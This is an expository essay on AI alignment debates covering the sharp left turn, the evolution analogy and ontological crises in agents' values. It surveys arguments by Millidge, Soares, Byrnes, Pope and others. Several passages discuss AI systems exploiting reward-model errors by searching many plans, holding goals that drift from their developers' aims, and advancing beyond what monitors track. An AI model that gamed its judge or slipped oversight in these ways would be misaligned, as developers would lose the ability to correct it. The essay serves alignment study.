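The researcher Beren Millidge thinks the comparison is backwards. His *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) starts from an offhand conjecture in a paper on training language models with human feedback. In this training, a reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. The conjecture was that the reward model usually generalizes better than the language model.

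Millidge takes this as a clue that judging an outcome is generally easier than bringing it about. Computer science has many such results. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, while someone given only 8,633 who tries the primes in order will need 24 attempts to find a factor. He sees the same pattern in people. Young children know when things aren't going the way they want, even in new situations, long before they can do much about it. Adults criticize far more outcomes than they could produce, and he thinks few human problems come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.

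He adds that AI reward models are often tiny, sometimes a single linear layer on top of a language model, and that developers have never had to put serious effort into them. He also argues that a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and usually do fine, whereas a system that is unsure how to build something has to explore.

Developers may be able to teach an AI their preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. For example, Steven Byrnes (2025) writes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against it.

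The small size of reward models is weaker evidence than it looks, because a linear layer trained on human ratings is very close to a linear probe. When it works, it shows that the underlying language model already encodes something like what people approve of. The probing studies provide the same kind of evidence, and here it comes from answers similar to those the raters saw.

A linear layer can give an unfamiliar input a very high score as easily as a very low one, so its scores aren't cautious by default. The cautious rule only helps if another part of the system detects that the input is unfamiliar.

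Judging is also harder when someone is trying to fool the judge. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives the top score to one plan in 10,000. A system that proposes plans without searching for a high score will benefit from such an error 0.01% of the time. A system that searches a million plans for the best score will find about 100 of these errors and prefer them to any honest plan with a lower score. Millidge acknowledges this problem, especially for a system that directly optimizes against a much weaker judge. Yudkowsky would add that people can't check a plan the way they check a multiplication, because its consequences depend on a world that no one fully understands.

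More fundamentally, the two sides mean different things by alignment. Millidge concludes that as AI systems become more capable, they are less and less likely to fail to *understand* our values. Soares can agree, since he expects the system to understand our values but not care about them. Millidge acknowledges this problem, saying he doesn't fully understand how developers would get values into the parts of an agent that act from habit rather than by planning. If his argument works, it shows that a good judge of our values will be available inside or alongside a very capable system, but developers would still have to connect that judge to what the system does.

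*Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* takes a middle position. As its title indicates, a system that actually has the right goal should stay aligned through the turn. But rewarding good behaviour may align only the behaviour, just as a strict upbringing can produce a well-behaved child who doesn't share the parents' values.

### Why flaws in goals last longer than flaws in skills

Every training environment has flaws, because labels contain mistakes, software has bugs, and systems find strategies that nobody thought of. These flaws matter much less for skills than for goals, so critics of Millidge can accept that judging is easy and still expect alignment to fall behind capabilities.

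Suppose a company trains a model to give honest financial advice, but its raters favour confident answers. The model still learns a lot about finance, and learning what impresses the raters builds skills that are useful elsewhere. So a flawed training environment usually still produces skills, though somewhat different ones from those intended. The effect on goals can be worse. A model with the simple goal of being honest would express uncertainty and get lower ratings, so training meant to produce honesty would favour a model that gives honesty slightly less weight.

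The two kinds of flaw still differ after training. Suppose the model has also picked up the false belief, common in old spreadsheets, that 1900 was a leap year. It writes a program that converts dates, and the early ones come out a day off. The model finds the error and stops trusting its first instinct. It does this without help because the mistake interfered with its task.

Now suppose the model notices that it likes to impress people. This desire hasn't caused anything to fail. The model may decide to get rid of it, but it will make that decision using its current values, which include impressing people. It could just as well decide to drop honesty instead.

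Optimists answer that a system can want to be corrected. If a model cares enough about doing what people intend, it will treat a gap between its goals and theirs as an error, like a leap-year bug in a program, and ask about it. Its understanding of human values, which even pessimists expect to be good, would then help correct its goals. But developers first have to make this desire strong and accurate enough to outweigh the model's other desires, and if they get it slightly wrong, no program will fail and reveal the mistake to the model. How accurate the desire has to be at the start is an open question, and it probably divides optimists and pessimists more than the ease of judging does.

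### When a system learns without supervision

Byrnes thinks that each side is right about some systems, and that the answer depends on how much a system learns by itself. In his account, open-ended progress requires generating new ideas, selecting the ones that hold up, and accumulating those so that later ideas can build on them. Science works this way. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody has given them new data.

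AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also improved without outside data, but it could use the rules of chess to determine exactly who had won. Proof-checking software can provide a similar check in mathematics. Law, military strategy and moral philosophy have no equivalent, so people rely on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent. Discernment itself improves with practice.

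Byrnes disagrees with Quintin Pope, a critic of the sharp left turn, who regards new training data as the main limit on how fast an AI could improve. On Pope's view, we could estimate how far a system had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its experiments and training runs. Byrnes replies that experiments only supply data, while discernment drives and directs progress. Much of the data already exists in published papers that no one has analysed well. If he is right, a system could go far beyond its training without doing anything a monitor would think to count.

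A system with all three ingredients keeps creating its own distribution shift by coming up with new options and new ways of describing the world. Its skills survive the shift because testing ideas against the world works in any field, but its aims have no comparable test. This is the argument from *AGI Ruin*, limited to systems that run the whole loop on their own. If people do the selecting, they can judge each new option as it comes up, and Millidge's point about judging holds.

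Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that publicly available models did not have the full loop to any significant degree, because they could accumulate what they worked out only within a single context or when their developers trained them further. He warned that this might already be out of date. The boundary is also blurry, because a model that saves notes and working code for later runs keeps some of what it worked out, even though its parameters stay the same. Byrnes expects the transition to take longer than one training run, perhaps a couple of years, and expects people to waste most of that time.

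He considers three reasons for optimism and doubts each of them. One is that people may stay in the loop, as they mostly do when they use AI as a tool. He is happy with that kind of use and accepts that it could make alignment researchers about 50% more productive. But many people hope for a tenfold increase, or for AI that replaces the researchers. He thinks this would take systems that run the loop themselves, which are the same systems the research was supposed to align.

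Good motives might still survive the loop. An AI that designs proteins might apply its inventiveness only to proteins and never to its own desires, but Byrnes asks how anyone would ensure that. Soares has argued that the loop requires a system to think about its own thinking, and that this leads it to reconsider its aims. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees, and considers this step neither safe by default nor hopeless.

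He also doubts that an obedient AI would be enough. Governments choose to fund research on dangerous viruses, though he thinks its risks far outweigh its benefits. An AI that follows their preferences won't stop them. An AI that argues them out of it must get its judgment from something other than those preferences, and then its understanding of what people want no longer makes it safe. The example also counts against Millidge's claim that people rarely mistake a bad situation for a good one.

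The remaining hope is that developers can do better than evolution did with us by looking inside a system and aiming its motivation at a concept it has learned. Stable value concepts would help this plan most directly, since it needs a concept to aim at. Byrnes says only that such plans aren't completely certain to cause human extinction. The chosen concept would have to guide the system correctly through unlimited rounds of the loop, each of which might change how the system represents the world. Nobody has ever locked in a learned concept as a permanent goal.

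Byrnes also describes an option he calls a cop-out, in which developers give AI systems social and moral drives somewhat like ours and then accept whatever the systems come to want after learning and reflection. We already treat the next generation of people this way. With this approach, a concept of harm wouldn't need to keep covering the same cases it covers now, but Byrnes doesn't think current training methods produce systems with such drives by default.

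A commenter on the post objected that developers give AI a far more detailed account of human values than evolution gave us, including court rulings, philosophy books and millions of personal stories. The commenter also expected slow progress, citing an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the compute needed for pretraining grows as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. At that rate, doubling the accuracy takes about a million times the compute. If each model is only slightly better than the last, developers can find and fix problems as they go.

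Byrnes replied that scaling is separate from the sharp left turn. People have much the same brains as they had 100,000 years ago, and in that time they have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. He argued that because the turn hasn't happened yet, we can't learn from current models whether their alignment would survive it.

This reply shares some of the weakness of Soares's, because the decisive evidence for it lies in the future. But Byrnes at least says what to watch for, which is whether systems build on their own discoveries without people choosing what to keep. His account also suggests a testable prediction, that alignment should degrade more with the number of unsupervised rounds of this a system has gone through than with its size. A modest model that works for weeks from its own notes could then show the problem sooner than a huge one that answers a single question.

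## Does human evolution support the sharp left turn?

Soares and Yudkowsky take their main example of a sharp left turn from human history. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves. An organism's inclusive genetic fitness measures how well it passes on its genes, either directly or through relatives. Full siblings share about half their genes, so helping your sister raise two extra children raises your fitness as much as having one more child yourself.

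Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger, sexual desire, fear of injury and love for their children, rather than a wish for high fitness. People who acted on these drives tended to leave more descendants, but nobody ate or had sex for the sake of their genes, because nobody knew that genes existed. When people later became able to reason about fitness, they didn't adopt it as a goal. Soares points out that they instead invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children. He expects AI systems likewise to keep the drives that training gave them and not adopt their developers' aims.

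The analogy with human evolution can serve as evidence that AI capabilities may leap ahead suddenly, as human ones did, and that goals fail to follow what training rewarded. A reader can accept either claim without the other, since an AI could improve gradually and still end up with the wrong goals, or improve abruptly and keep the right ones.

### Why human capabilities jumped

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but he says this learning is lost when they die, because their offspring inherit only genes, which selection changes slightly in each generation. Humans also use culture to pass on some of what they learn, so each generation learns from better material than the one before.

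He estimates how much difference this makes. A brain that updates itself twice a second for a 20-year generation makes about 1.2 billion updates, while selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reaches later generations, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The estimate assumes that an update in one brain is worth at least as much as a generation of selection across a whole population, which is hard to check. But even if the estimate is 1,000 times too high, culture still advances about 100 times as fast.

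In Pope's account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the sudden acceleration came when learning began to accumulate across lifetimes. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, because they put most of their compute into one large training run rather than millions of small ones whose results they throw away. They do train each new model from scratch, but the new run is much larger than the last. If it uses ten times as much compute, reusing everything from the previous run would be like adding only 10% more compute.

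Pope says that to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to build a learner whose own training objective doesn't mention human values, give it about a billion times as much optimization as the process that designs it, and let it run without supervision. He considers this a terrible idea even for someone who cares only about capabilities.

He compares evolution to a car maker called EVO-Inc., some of whose cars exploded. Someone warns that other companies' cars will explode too once they can carry superhuman loads, although none of the prototypes has exploded. Investigators then find that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers may still need to worry about fuel tanks catching fire in a crash, but EVO-Inc.'s record won't help them with that, and it might even mislead them into putting armour between the driver and the wheels.

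Pope concludes that if we understand why human capabilities jumped, and the cause is missing from AI development, we should stop citing evolution when we forecast AI progress, even as an illustration.

He still thinks rapid progress is possible, because AI systems might speed up AI research or seek out training data that gives them new skills. He expects these processes to produce smaller jumps than culture did, and he thinks developers can test in advance whether they threaten alignment. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent capabilities advances, and he expects no catastrophic interference between technique and advance in any of the 88 pairs. He is more worried about systems that repeatedly refine their own training data, since models get their values mostly from data.

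Pope makes an exception for alignment techniques that depend on the details of a model's internal structure, because a new architecture may require new techniques. Much of the evidence for stable value concepts comes from looking inside models. A new architecture is less of a problem for linear probes than for maps of individual circuits, since researchers train a new probe for each model anyway.

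### Does the explanation make the evidence worthless?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He thinks Pope's rule would rule out most arguments from historical comparison, because two cases rarely share an exact mechanism. He also imagines a history in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argues that we would surely take this as a reason to doubt the sharp left turn, so the actual history has to be at least slight evidence for it.

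The size of the update depends on how likely the jump was anyway. Suppose we give even odds to a general tendency for learners to leap ahead of the process that trains them, and this tendency would have made the human jump 95% likely. If culture alone would have made the jump 90% likely, seeing it happen raises the tendency's probability from 50% to only 51%. If culture alone would have made it 20% likely, the probability rises to 83%. Pope thinks anyone who knew about the bottleneck could easily have predicted the jump, so he should expect an update close to zero. Mowshowitz is right that the jump is some evidence for the tendency, but it is very weak evidence if Pope's history is correct.

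Mowshowitz also finds Pope's three conditions too strict. He argues that a learner could escape control without anyone building it deliberately, and that it wouldn't need a billionfold advantage. This is a fair warning about AI, but Pope meant the conditions to describe a repeat of the human mechanism, not every way alignment could fail.

Mowshowitz says of EVO-Inc. that if a company with landmines for hubcaps had built the world's best cars, we would learn something about whether to trust companies. Pope chose clowns so that the cause would have nothing to do with ordinary companies. The example illustrates Pope's view well, but it doesn't show that evolution differs from AI development as much as the clowns differ from other car makers.

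A better point for Mowshowitz is that the ways Pope himself thinks AI could progress rapidly resemble human culture. AI systems that improve the training of later systems are like people who work out how to teach others. Systems that gather new training data are like parents who prepare lessons for their children. Pope grants a vague similarity. Mowshowitz expects many copies of a human-level AI researcher, working at machine speed, to compress the next stage of progress into a few years. By comparison, the industrial age has taken centuries and the information age decades. That would be very fast, but a sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail.

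Pope's rule also requires us to know what caused the human jump, and another critic argues that we don't. Animals could pass on what they learned long before humans did, including through imitation and parental teaching. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another animal perform it. This seems to give offspring a way to learn a lot from their parents. If passing on more learning was so valuable, it is odd that other species missed out on most of the benefit.

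The critic suggests that culture itself was new, and that it worked like a second evolutionary search, in which ideas spread and competed across many brains. This search found fire, symbolic language and trade. To show how this differs from Pope's story, the critic imagines a world where anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their fitness by half. Our ancestors in that world could always have passed on 128 bits, but their fitness jumps only after somebody happens to find the right ones.

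This matters for AI because a company can tell whether it is throwing away most of what its systems learn, but not whether one more discovery would make their capabilities jump. Pope could reply that animals learn by imitation how to do something but not why it works, so their learning hardly builds up even when some of it survives. But then the cause would be accumulation rather than transmission. Byrnes similarly objects that Pope explains how people pass on ideas but neglects how they select the good ones and build on them. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that AI systems didn't yet do this on their own. If that is still true, they may still have a transition ahead of them.

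The human jump is therefore weak evidence for a sudden jump in AI. It shows that a learner can become much more capable without much change to its design, but not whether AI development contains anything like the missing string.

### Do people still want what selection favoured?

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares tries to separate claims about goals that people often confuse. He hopes everyone will accept that humans don't literally maximize their genetic fitness. As an example, he imagines an offer to replace his enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that finds safe, fertile places more efficiently. The offer would also make him more attractive, to offset any mates he lost by not appreciating art. Soares would refuse, even though a fitness maximizer would accept.

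He also asks whether you would stop loving your children if they swapped their genomes for silicon, and whether you would like someone to kill you now and use your atoms for a machine that spreads your genes. Answers to such strange questions may not reveal much about what drives people, but ordinary behaviour also suggests that people don't explicitly want genetic fitness. If they did, Byrnes says, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors.

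Soares's more controversial claim is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that our values include fitness. We care about children, which is close to caring about fitness, but under extreme conditions the two lead to different choices. Similarly, an AI that cares about something close to goodness and has the power to reshape the world could make different choices from one that cares about goodness itself.

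Kaj Sotala, whose 2023 post Byrnes discusses, argues that the usual story misdescribes evolution because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not itself what is selected. In English peppered moths, for example, the selected trait is colour. Suppose a light moth has 300 offspring and 1% survive to breed, which gives it a fitness of 3. On soot-blackened trees, 1.33% of a dark moth's offspring survive, so its fitness is 4 and dark moths spread. When the air clears, selection favours light moths again.

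In the same way, selection favoured people who liked sweet food, wanted sex and cared for their children. We still do all three, so in Sotala's terms our goals have mostly stayed the same. He takes this as weak evidence that AI alignment will hold up too. Developers can reward the same thing throughout training, whereas selection kept changing which traits it favoured and left people with many competing desires.

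Defenders of the analogy can accept nearly all of this, because they never claimed that new drives appeared from nowhere. They worry that old drives persist while their consequences change. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* gives the example of human taste buds, which suited people who ate apples and roast rabbit and often came close to starving, but which work against us now that chocolate is cheap.

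An AI could keep just as closely to what training selected. The financial adviser whose raters favoured confident answers could go on sounding confident long after confidence has stopped correlating with accuracy. Sotala's distinction is useful here because it directs attention to the trait that training produced, which can differ from what the developers meant to reward even if they reward the same thing throughout.

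Jacob Cannell makes a bolder claim in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He says that critics should judge evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes, not by people's motives. By that measure, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. We also find no ruins left by other species that became too intelligent to reproduce. Contraception hasn't reversed humans' success, and he notes that people used forms of it at least 5,000 years ago. If too many people stopped having children, genes that make people consciously want descendants would spread.

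Commenters on the post object that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes, whatever happens to the total population. A gene whose carriers always have 10% more offspring than others will take over even if it halves the population as it spreads. A large human population therefore doesn't show that people maximize what selection favours. Cannell replies that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans are not a failure by any reasonable one. He compares human history with the disaster that pessimists expect from AI, which would mean a score of zero.

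He is right that humans didn't reduce evolution's score to zero. But the missing ruins are weak evidence, because we know of no other species that reached our level and could have failed. His safeguard is also hard to apply to AI. Selection continues to act on every generation, so it can correct a species that stops reproducing. Developers would have a similar safeguard only if they could still retrain a system after its goals had gone wrong.

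Katja Grace reaches a similar conclusion in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), which calls humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection" in an expansive sense. A commenter replies that this supports the claim that AI will be good at surviving, not that it will do what we tried to train it to do. That seems logically right to me, because a system can thrive and multiply without serving the people who made it.

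### A designer who returns after 100,000 years

Pope also objects to the claim about goals. People today grew up with different rewards and experiences from ancient people, so the two groups are more like two training runs on different data. Comparing them tells us little about how a single trained model will behave on new inputs, which would be like moving an ancient person to the modern world.

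This does not reassure Mowshowitz, because developers will also keep training new systems on new data. If values depend heavily on the details of that training, each new system could end up with different ones. Both points are fair. The human example fits systems that continue to learn, or a series of successors, much better than it fits a model with fixed parameters.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he replaces evolution in the analogy with a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests some in Africa, adjusts the design until they behave well, then leaves and returns in 2025.

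| In the story | In AI development |
|---|---|
| Ev designs a brain and its innate drives | Programmers write the learning algorithm and the rewards |
| A person learns during their life | The AI trains |
| Adults keep learning | The trained AI keeps learning |
| Humans live unsupervised for 100,000 years | AI systems work things out without detailed human approval |

Ev would recognize the drives she installed, but much of what people do with them would surprise her. Some people care intensely about tattoos or the position of Jupiter. Others dislike the appetite or attention span she gave them and change it with Ozempic or Adderall. She installed a drive to explore so that people would learn about their surroundings, but now they use it to explore video games. Byrnes sees people drifting over time towards things that satisfy innate drives more directly than anything early humans had in Africa,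 such as ice cream and fentanyl.

During the tests in Africa, people behaved much as fitness required, though none of them had fitness as a goal. The lack of that goal mattered more once they could transform their environment. Whether Ev should be pleased with the result depends on what she wanted, which Byrnes deliberately leaves open. If people replace their DNA with a cancer-proof substitute, she might be delighted or appalled. The tests would have satisfied her either way, so she couldn't have learned from them whether she would like the future she was going to get.

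The story also addresses Pope's point that humans removed a bottleneck that existed only once. Byrnes imagines that Ev has also designed wasps and trees and checked on them after 5,000 generations. When they surprised her, it was usually because the climate had changed or a new species had arrived. But humans changed their own circumstances, and they are still doing so. Byrnes is confident that Ev would be even more shocked if she came back after another 100,000 years.

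He grants that Ev is a poor developer who could have foreseen many of the surprises. He hopes AI programmers will do better, though he doubts that all of them will try. An AI that can invent new technology will also have options its programmers never considered.

Real developers can also test a system in a closed environment and study its internal workings before they release it, which Ev didn't do. Byrnes supports doing both but doesn't expect them to give high confidence. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can observe his own mind, yet he remains radically uncertain about what humanity will be like in the future.

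Supervision is a bigger difference. Ev stayed on Mount Olympus for 100,000 years, whereas developers can check a system's work, look inside it while it runs, and try to make it accept correction. Byrnes says this "really changes the mental image" if people can sustain the supervision. The Ev story therefore applies to a closely supervised system only to the extent that the supervision fails.

### The concept our ancestors lacked

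The analogy is also weak when applied to value concepts. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection couldn't attach their motives to one. The biologist William Hamilton worked out inclusive fitness only in 1964. Language models, by contrast, encode concepts of harm and fairness before developers begin to shape their behaviour, as the probes of base models showed.

Developers therefore have a target and better means of reaching it. Training adjusts a network's parameters directly, whereas natural selection can only favour some whole organisms over others. Pope argues that this direct access gives developers much more control than evolution had. That holds at least for the cases that come up in training, but a precisely adjusted network can still respond to an unfamiliar case in a way nobody intended.

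The missing concept probably also isn't the whole reason people don't pursue fitness. Our ancestors surely knew what a grandchild was. Someone who wanted grandchildren above all else, and planned well for them, might have had more of them than someone who also cared about comfort, curiosity and status. Yet selection didn't make most people want grandchildren above all else.

There may be reasons for this that don't apply to AI. For people who knew nothing about germs or nutrition, simple drives may have worked better than long-range plans. Genes also have to set up a newborn's drives before the child has learned any concepts, while post-training begins with a network that already has them. Still, the example of grandchildren suggests that a useful concept doesn't become a system's main goal just because it is available.

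The strongest part of the analogy is that many people today understand genetic fitness, can see how to increase their own, and don't want to. This is true whether or not culture caused the human jump, and however we score evolution's success. It shows that a capable reasoner can learn what the process that shaped it favoured without coming to want it. A model could likewise encode human values accurately without using them to decide what to pursue.

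People acquired their drives long before they acquired the concept of fitness, whereas language models learn about human values before post-training shapes most of their behaviour. The human case is therefore weak evidence about a system that learns the concepts first. It is more relevant to concepts that a system learns after its motives have formed. For example, a model might come to understand years later what its developers meant by "harm", and have no more reason to adopt that meaning than people have to adopt genetic fitness as a goal.

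Parental love is a more hopeful case. Our ancestors could recognize their children, selection favored those who loved them, and that love has survived farming, cities and contraception. But as Soares's question about silicon suggests, many parents would go on loving children who no longer had genes. Their love has lasted because they love the child rather than the genetic fitness that this love once promoted. An AI's aversion to harm might last just as well, and it would protect us if training had taught the AI to avoid harm itself rather than something that usually accompanied harm in training, such as a rater's disapproval.

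## What happens to a value when the world model behind it changes?

An AI that wants to avoid harm, and not just a rater's disapproval, still has to work out which events are harmful. To do that it relies on its ontology, the kinds of things and states it uses to model the world. If it learns enough to replace that ontology, goals stated in the old terms may no longer have a clear meaning. Such an ontology shift can cause trouble even for a system that has exactly the goal its developers wanted.

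### How de Blanc carries a goal across

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* treats this as a translation problem. A programmer writes a simple model of the world and assigns each state in it a number, its utility. When the agent later adopts a different model, those utilities are not defined for the new states.

A programmer could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because programmers care about what the agent does to the world, and the readings are only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

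He works with finite state models, which have a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensation that depends on that state. For each action *x*, a table *Tˣ* gives the probability of each move between states. Another table, *A*, gives the probability of each sensation in each state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

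A translation *φ* describes each new state as a mixture of old ones, with weights that add up to one. The utility of a new state *s* is then the weighted average

*U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U₀(o)*

where the sum runs over the old states *o*.

The hard part is choosing *φ*. De Blanc wants it to depend on how the two models work and not on how anyone has labelled their states. If the models are identical apart from the labels, *φ* should match their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, almost exactly. He therefore adds a second translation, here called *ψ*, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair that lets each model simulate the other as well as possible. That means minimizing

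*Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)*

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as the second becomes a worse stand-in for the first. In the first term, the agent starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of action *x* there, and translates the prediction back. The sum compares that with what the new model predicts directly. (The formula printed in the paper has slightly different sensor terms, but their dimensions don't fit together. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

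De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. His program starts from random translations and improves them step by step, and the best of ten runs gave the matches in this table. The last column applies the same matches to a goal he didn't consider, which is to stand in old location 3.

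| New location | Old location it matches | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old location 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (weight 0.503) or 3 (weight 0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's goal survives perfectly, because the agent can recognize the right end of the corridor in both models. With the other goal, the new middle location is worth about half as much as its neighbour, and it's hard to say whether that is correct. De Blanc remarks that translating into the other model and back nearly recovers the starting point, which is true at the ends of the corridor, but the new middle location maps back to itself with a weight of only 28%.

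In the corridor example, it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, criticizes writers on this subject for typically choosing such examples.

De Blanc acknowledges that his method is ad hoc, covers only finite state models, and takes too much computation for large ones. The search found several different solutions, so the answer can depend on where the search starts. He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors change, or if its new model has continuous quantities or a different time step. *What's a good ontology?* (2015) describes De Blanc's paper as a preliminary attempt, and adds that people build each new ontology relative to the one they already have. If AI systems do the same, they should at least have plenty of material for translating between the old ontology and the new one.

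### A person who runs as software

Suppose an agent's old ontology has two states for a person, alive with utility 1 and dead with utility 0. Its new ontology adds a third, a person running as software. The new state's utility equals the weight that the translation between the two ontologies gives to "alive".

If the agent matches the software person to the old states by how the person converses, it might give "alive" a weight of 0.9, so the new state has a utility of 0.9. If it matches by metabolism instead, the weight and the utility might both be 0.1.

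De Blanc's sensor term can produce both numbers, depending on what the sensor tests. In one case, the agent's only sensor reports whether someone passes a test of conversation. Living people always pass, dead people never do, and the software person passes 90% of the time. The old model predicts these results best if the software person counts as 90% alive. If the sensor tests for metabolism instead, the best weight falls to 0.1, because the machine gives off heat but doesn't breathe or grow, so it passes only 10% of the tests.

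An agent with both sensors still faces the choice. If it runs the two kinds of test equally often, the best weight is 0.5, and if it runs three tests of conversation for each test of metabolism, the best weight is 0.7. So the worth of a person would depend on how often the agent runs each test. De Blanc's full formula also compares how the states change over time, which would add evidence, but someone would still have to decide which similarities should count.

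The difference can change what the agent does. Suppose a patient is dying, and the agent can either operate, with a 50% chance of saving them, or make a software copy of them, which always works but destroys the body. Operating has an expected utility of 0.5. An agent that matches by conversation makes the copy, and one that matches by metabolism operates.

Both agents still have the same concept of being alive and apply it correctly to every case in the old ontology. A linear probe trained and tested on those cases would reveal no problem in either agent. The old concept never specified which feature of living people mattered, because those features always occurred together.

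People haven't settled whom "us" includes either, and an AI system told to protect "us" would need an answer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, the philosopher Andrea Sauchelli asks whom the word refers to in the warning that AI may kill us all, and why it couldn't include superintelligent AI systems.

### Which values would survive?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo worries that not many human values would fit naturally into a much more sophisticated ontology. One of his examples is a person who disapproves of betting. If she learns to see every action under uncertainty as a kind of bet, betting is no longer a very basic category, and she may find it hard to keep objecting to it.

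Ngo thinks many values are in this position because they are generalizations of rules of thumb we learned for satisfying our innate drives. Rules of thumb tend to be limited and messy. Even if we declare that we now care about one for its own sake, Ngo expects it to hold up badly once we understand what lies behind it, especially if we try to apply it on a large scale. He suggests that even happiness might not make much sense as a concept to someone who completely understood minds.

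Better understanding can also make similar values diverge. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Ngo imagines two people who reject coercion. They then start to think of a mind as a collection of parts that put pressure on one another, for example through guilt. One decides that only coercion of other people is wrong. The other begins to object to coercion inside her own mind as well. Their values were very similar and are now quite different, though neither has made a mistake.

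Some readers of Ngo's argument think opposition to betting can survive it. Buying groceries carries little risk and roulette carries a lot, so a person can oppose only roulette even if both involve uncertainty. That seems right, and it shows that a better theory can turn a sharp boundary into a matter of degree without removing anyone's reason to care about it.

Another reader goes further, claiming that real values always survive. On this view, when your picture of the world changes, either the thing you valued is still there in the new picture, or you really valued something that accompanied it, or your supposed value was only a useful rule for reaching other goals. People didn't stop valuing each other when they learned that they are made of atoms. A critic raises the case of a robot that values only pleasure and learns that nothing in its universe can feel any. The reader replies that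 everything is then worth nothing to the robot, but its values haven't changed.

This defence is consistent, but it moves the change from the value itself to the interpretation of what the value was about. That shouldn't reassure developers, because a system could conclude that its aversion to killing was always about metabolism, delete the software people, and by this account still have the same values.

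### Why not keep the old ontology?

De Blanc assumes that the agent gives up its old ontology. A commenter on a 2011 forum post by Stuart Armstrong objected that an agent of this general kind never has to. If its goal and starting beliefs use the same ontology, it will interpret everything it sees in those terms. If that ontology is rich enough, the agent will model the new facts within it, much as a program can simulate one kind of computer on another. If the ontology is too poor, the agent will become more and more confused. In both cases, its goal still applies unchanged.

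The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in 2012 that people do something similar. We keep our everyday picture of the world and use physics only for particular problems, so we never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Someone remarked in another discussion that physics students usually keep their taste in art and their interest in sex after a first course in quantum mechanics.

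A deeper account of familiar things may well leave values unchanged. It's less clear that keeping the old ontology helps with a new kind of thing. Suppose the agent keeps its two states, "alive" and "dead", and meets a software person, who talks but doesn't breathe. In the agent's model, a living person appears to talk without breathing once in a million observations, when the breathing monitor fails. A dead person appears to do so once in ten million, when somebody has left a recording playing beside the body. If the agent considered both states equally likely beforehand, it now gives "alive" a probability of 91%. If the two rates were swapped, that probability would be 9%.

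The old goal still applies, as the commenter said, but the verdict now depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody had any reason to get right. The commenter acknowledged a version of this problem when they said that a goal written by human designers might no longer correspond to reality in the way the designers intended.

### Does the world favour certain concepts?

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a more general reason to expect concepts to survive. The hypothesis is that different minds will learn the same useful summaries of the world, and that everyday human concepts are those summaries. Wentworth (2021) presents this in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* as an empirical claim that still needs testing.

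He illustrates such a summary with balls bouncing around in a box. A tiny error about the direction of one ball grows with every collision, until the starting positions no longer help to predict where the balls are. The total energy, the number of balls and the size of the box remain predictable. Any good predictor will track these quantities, whatever its theory of what balls are made of.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about part of this problem. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two sets of observations, *X₁* and *X₂*, but may explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that her variable, *Λ*, is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows Bob's can work out hers. They assume that both agents' variables satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once you know the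 variable, *X₁* gives you no further information about *X₂*. Under that assumption, Alice has her guarantee exactly when *Λ* also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, which means that you can work out *Λ* from *X₁* alone and also from *X₂* alone. A variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

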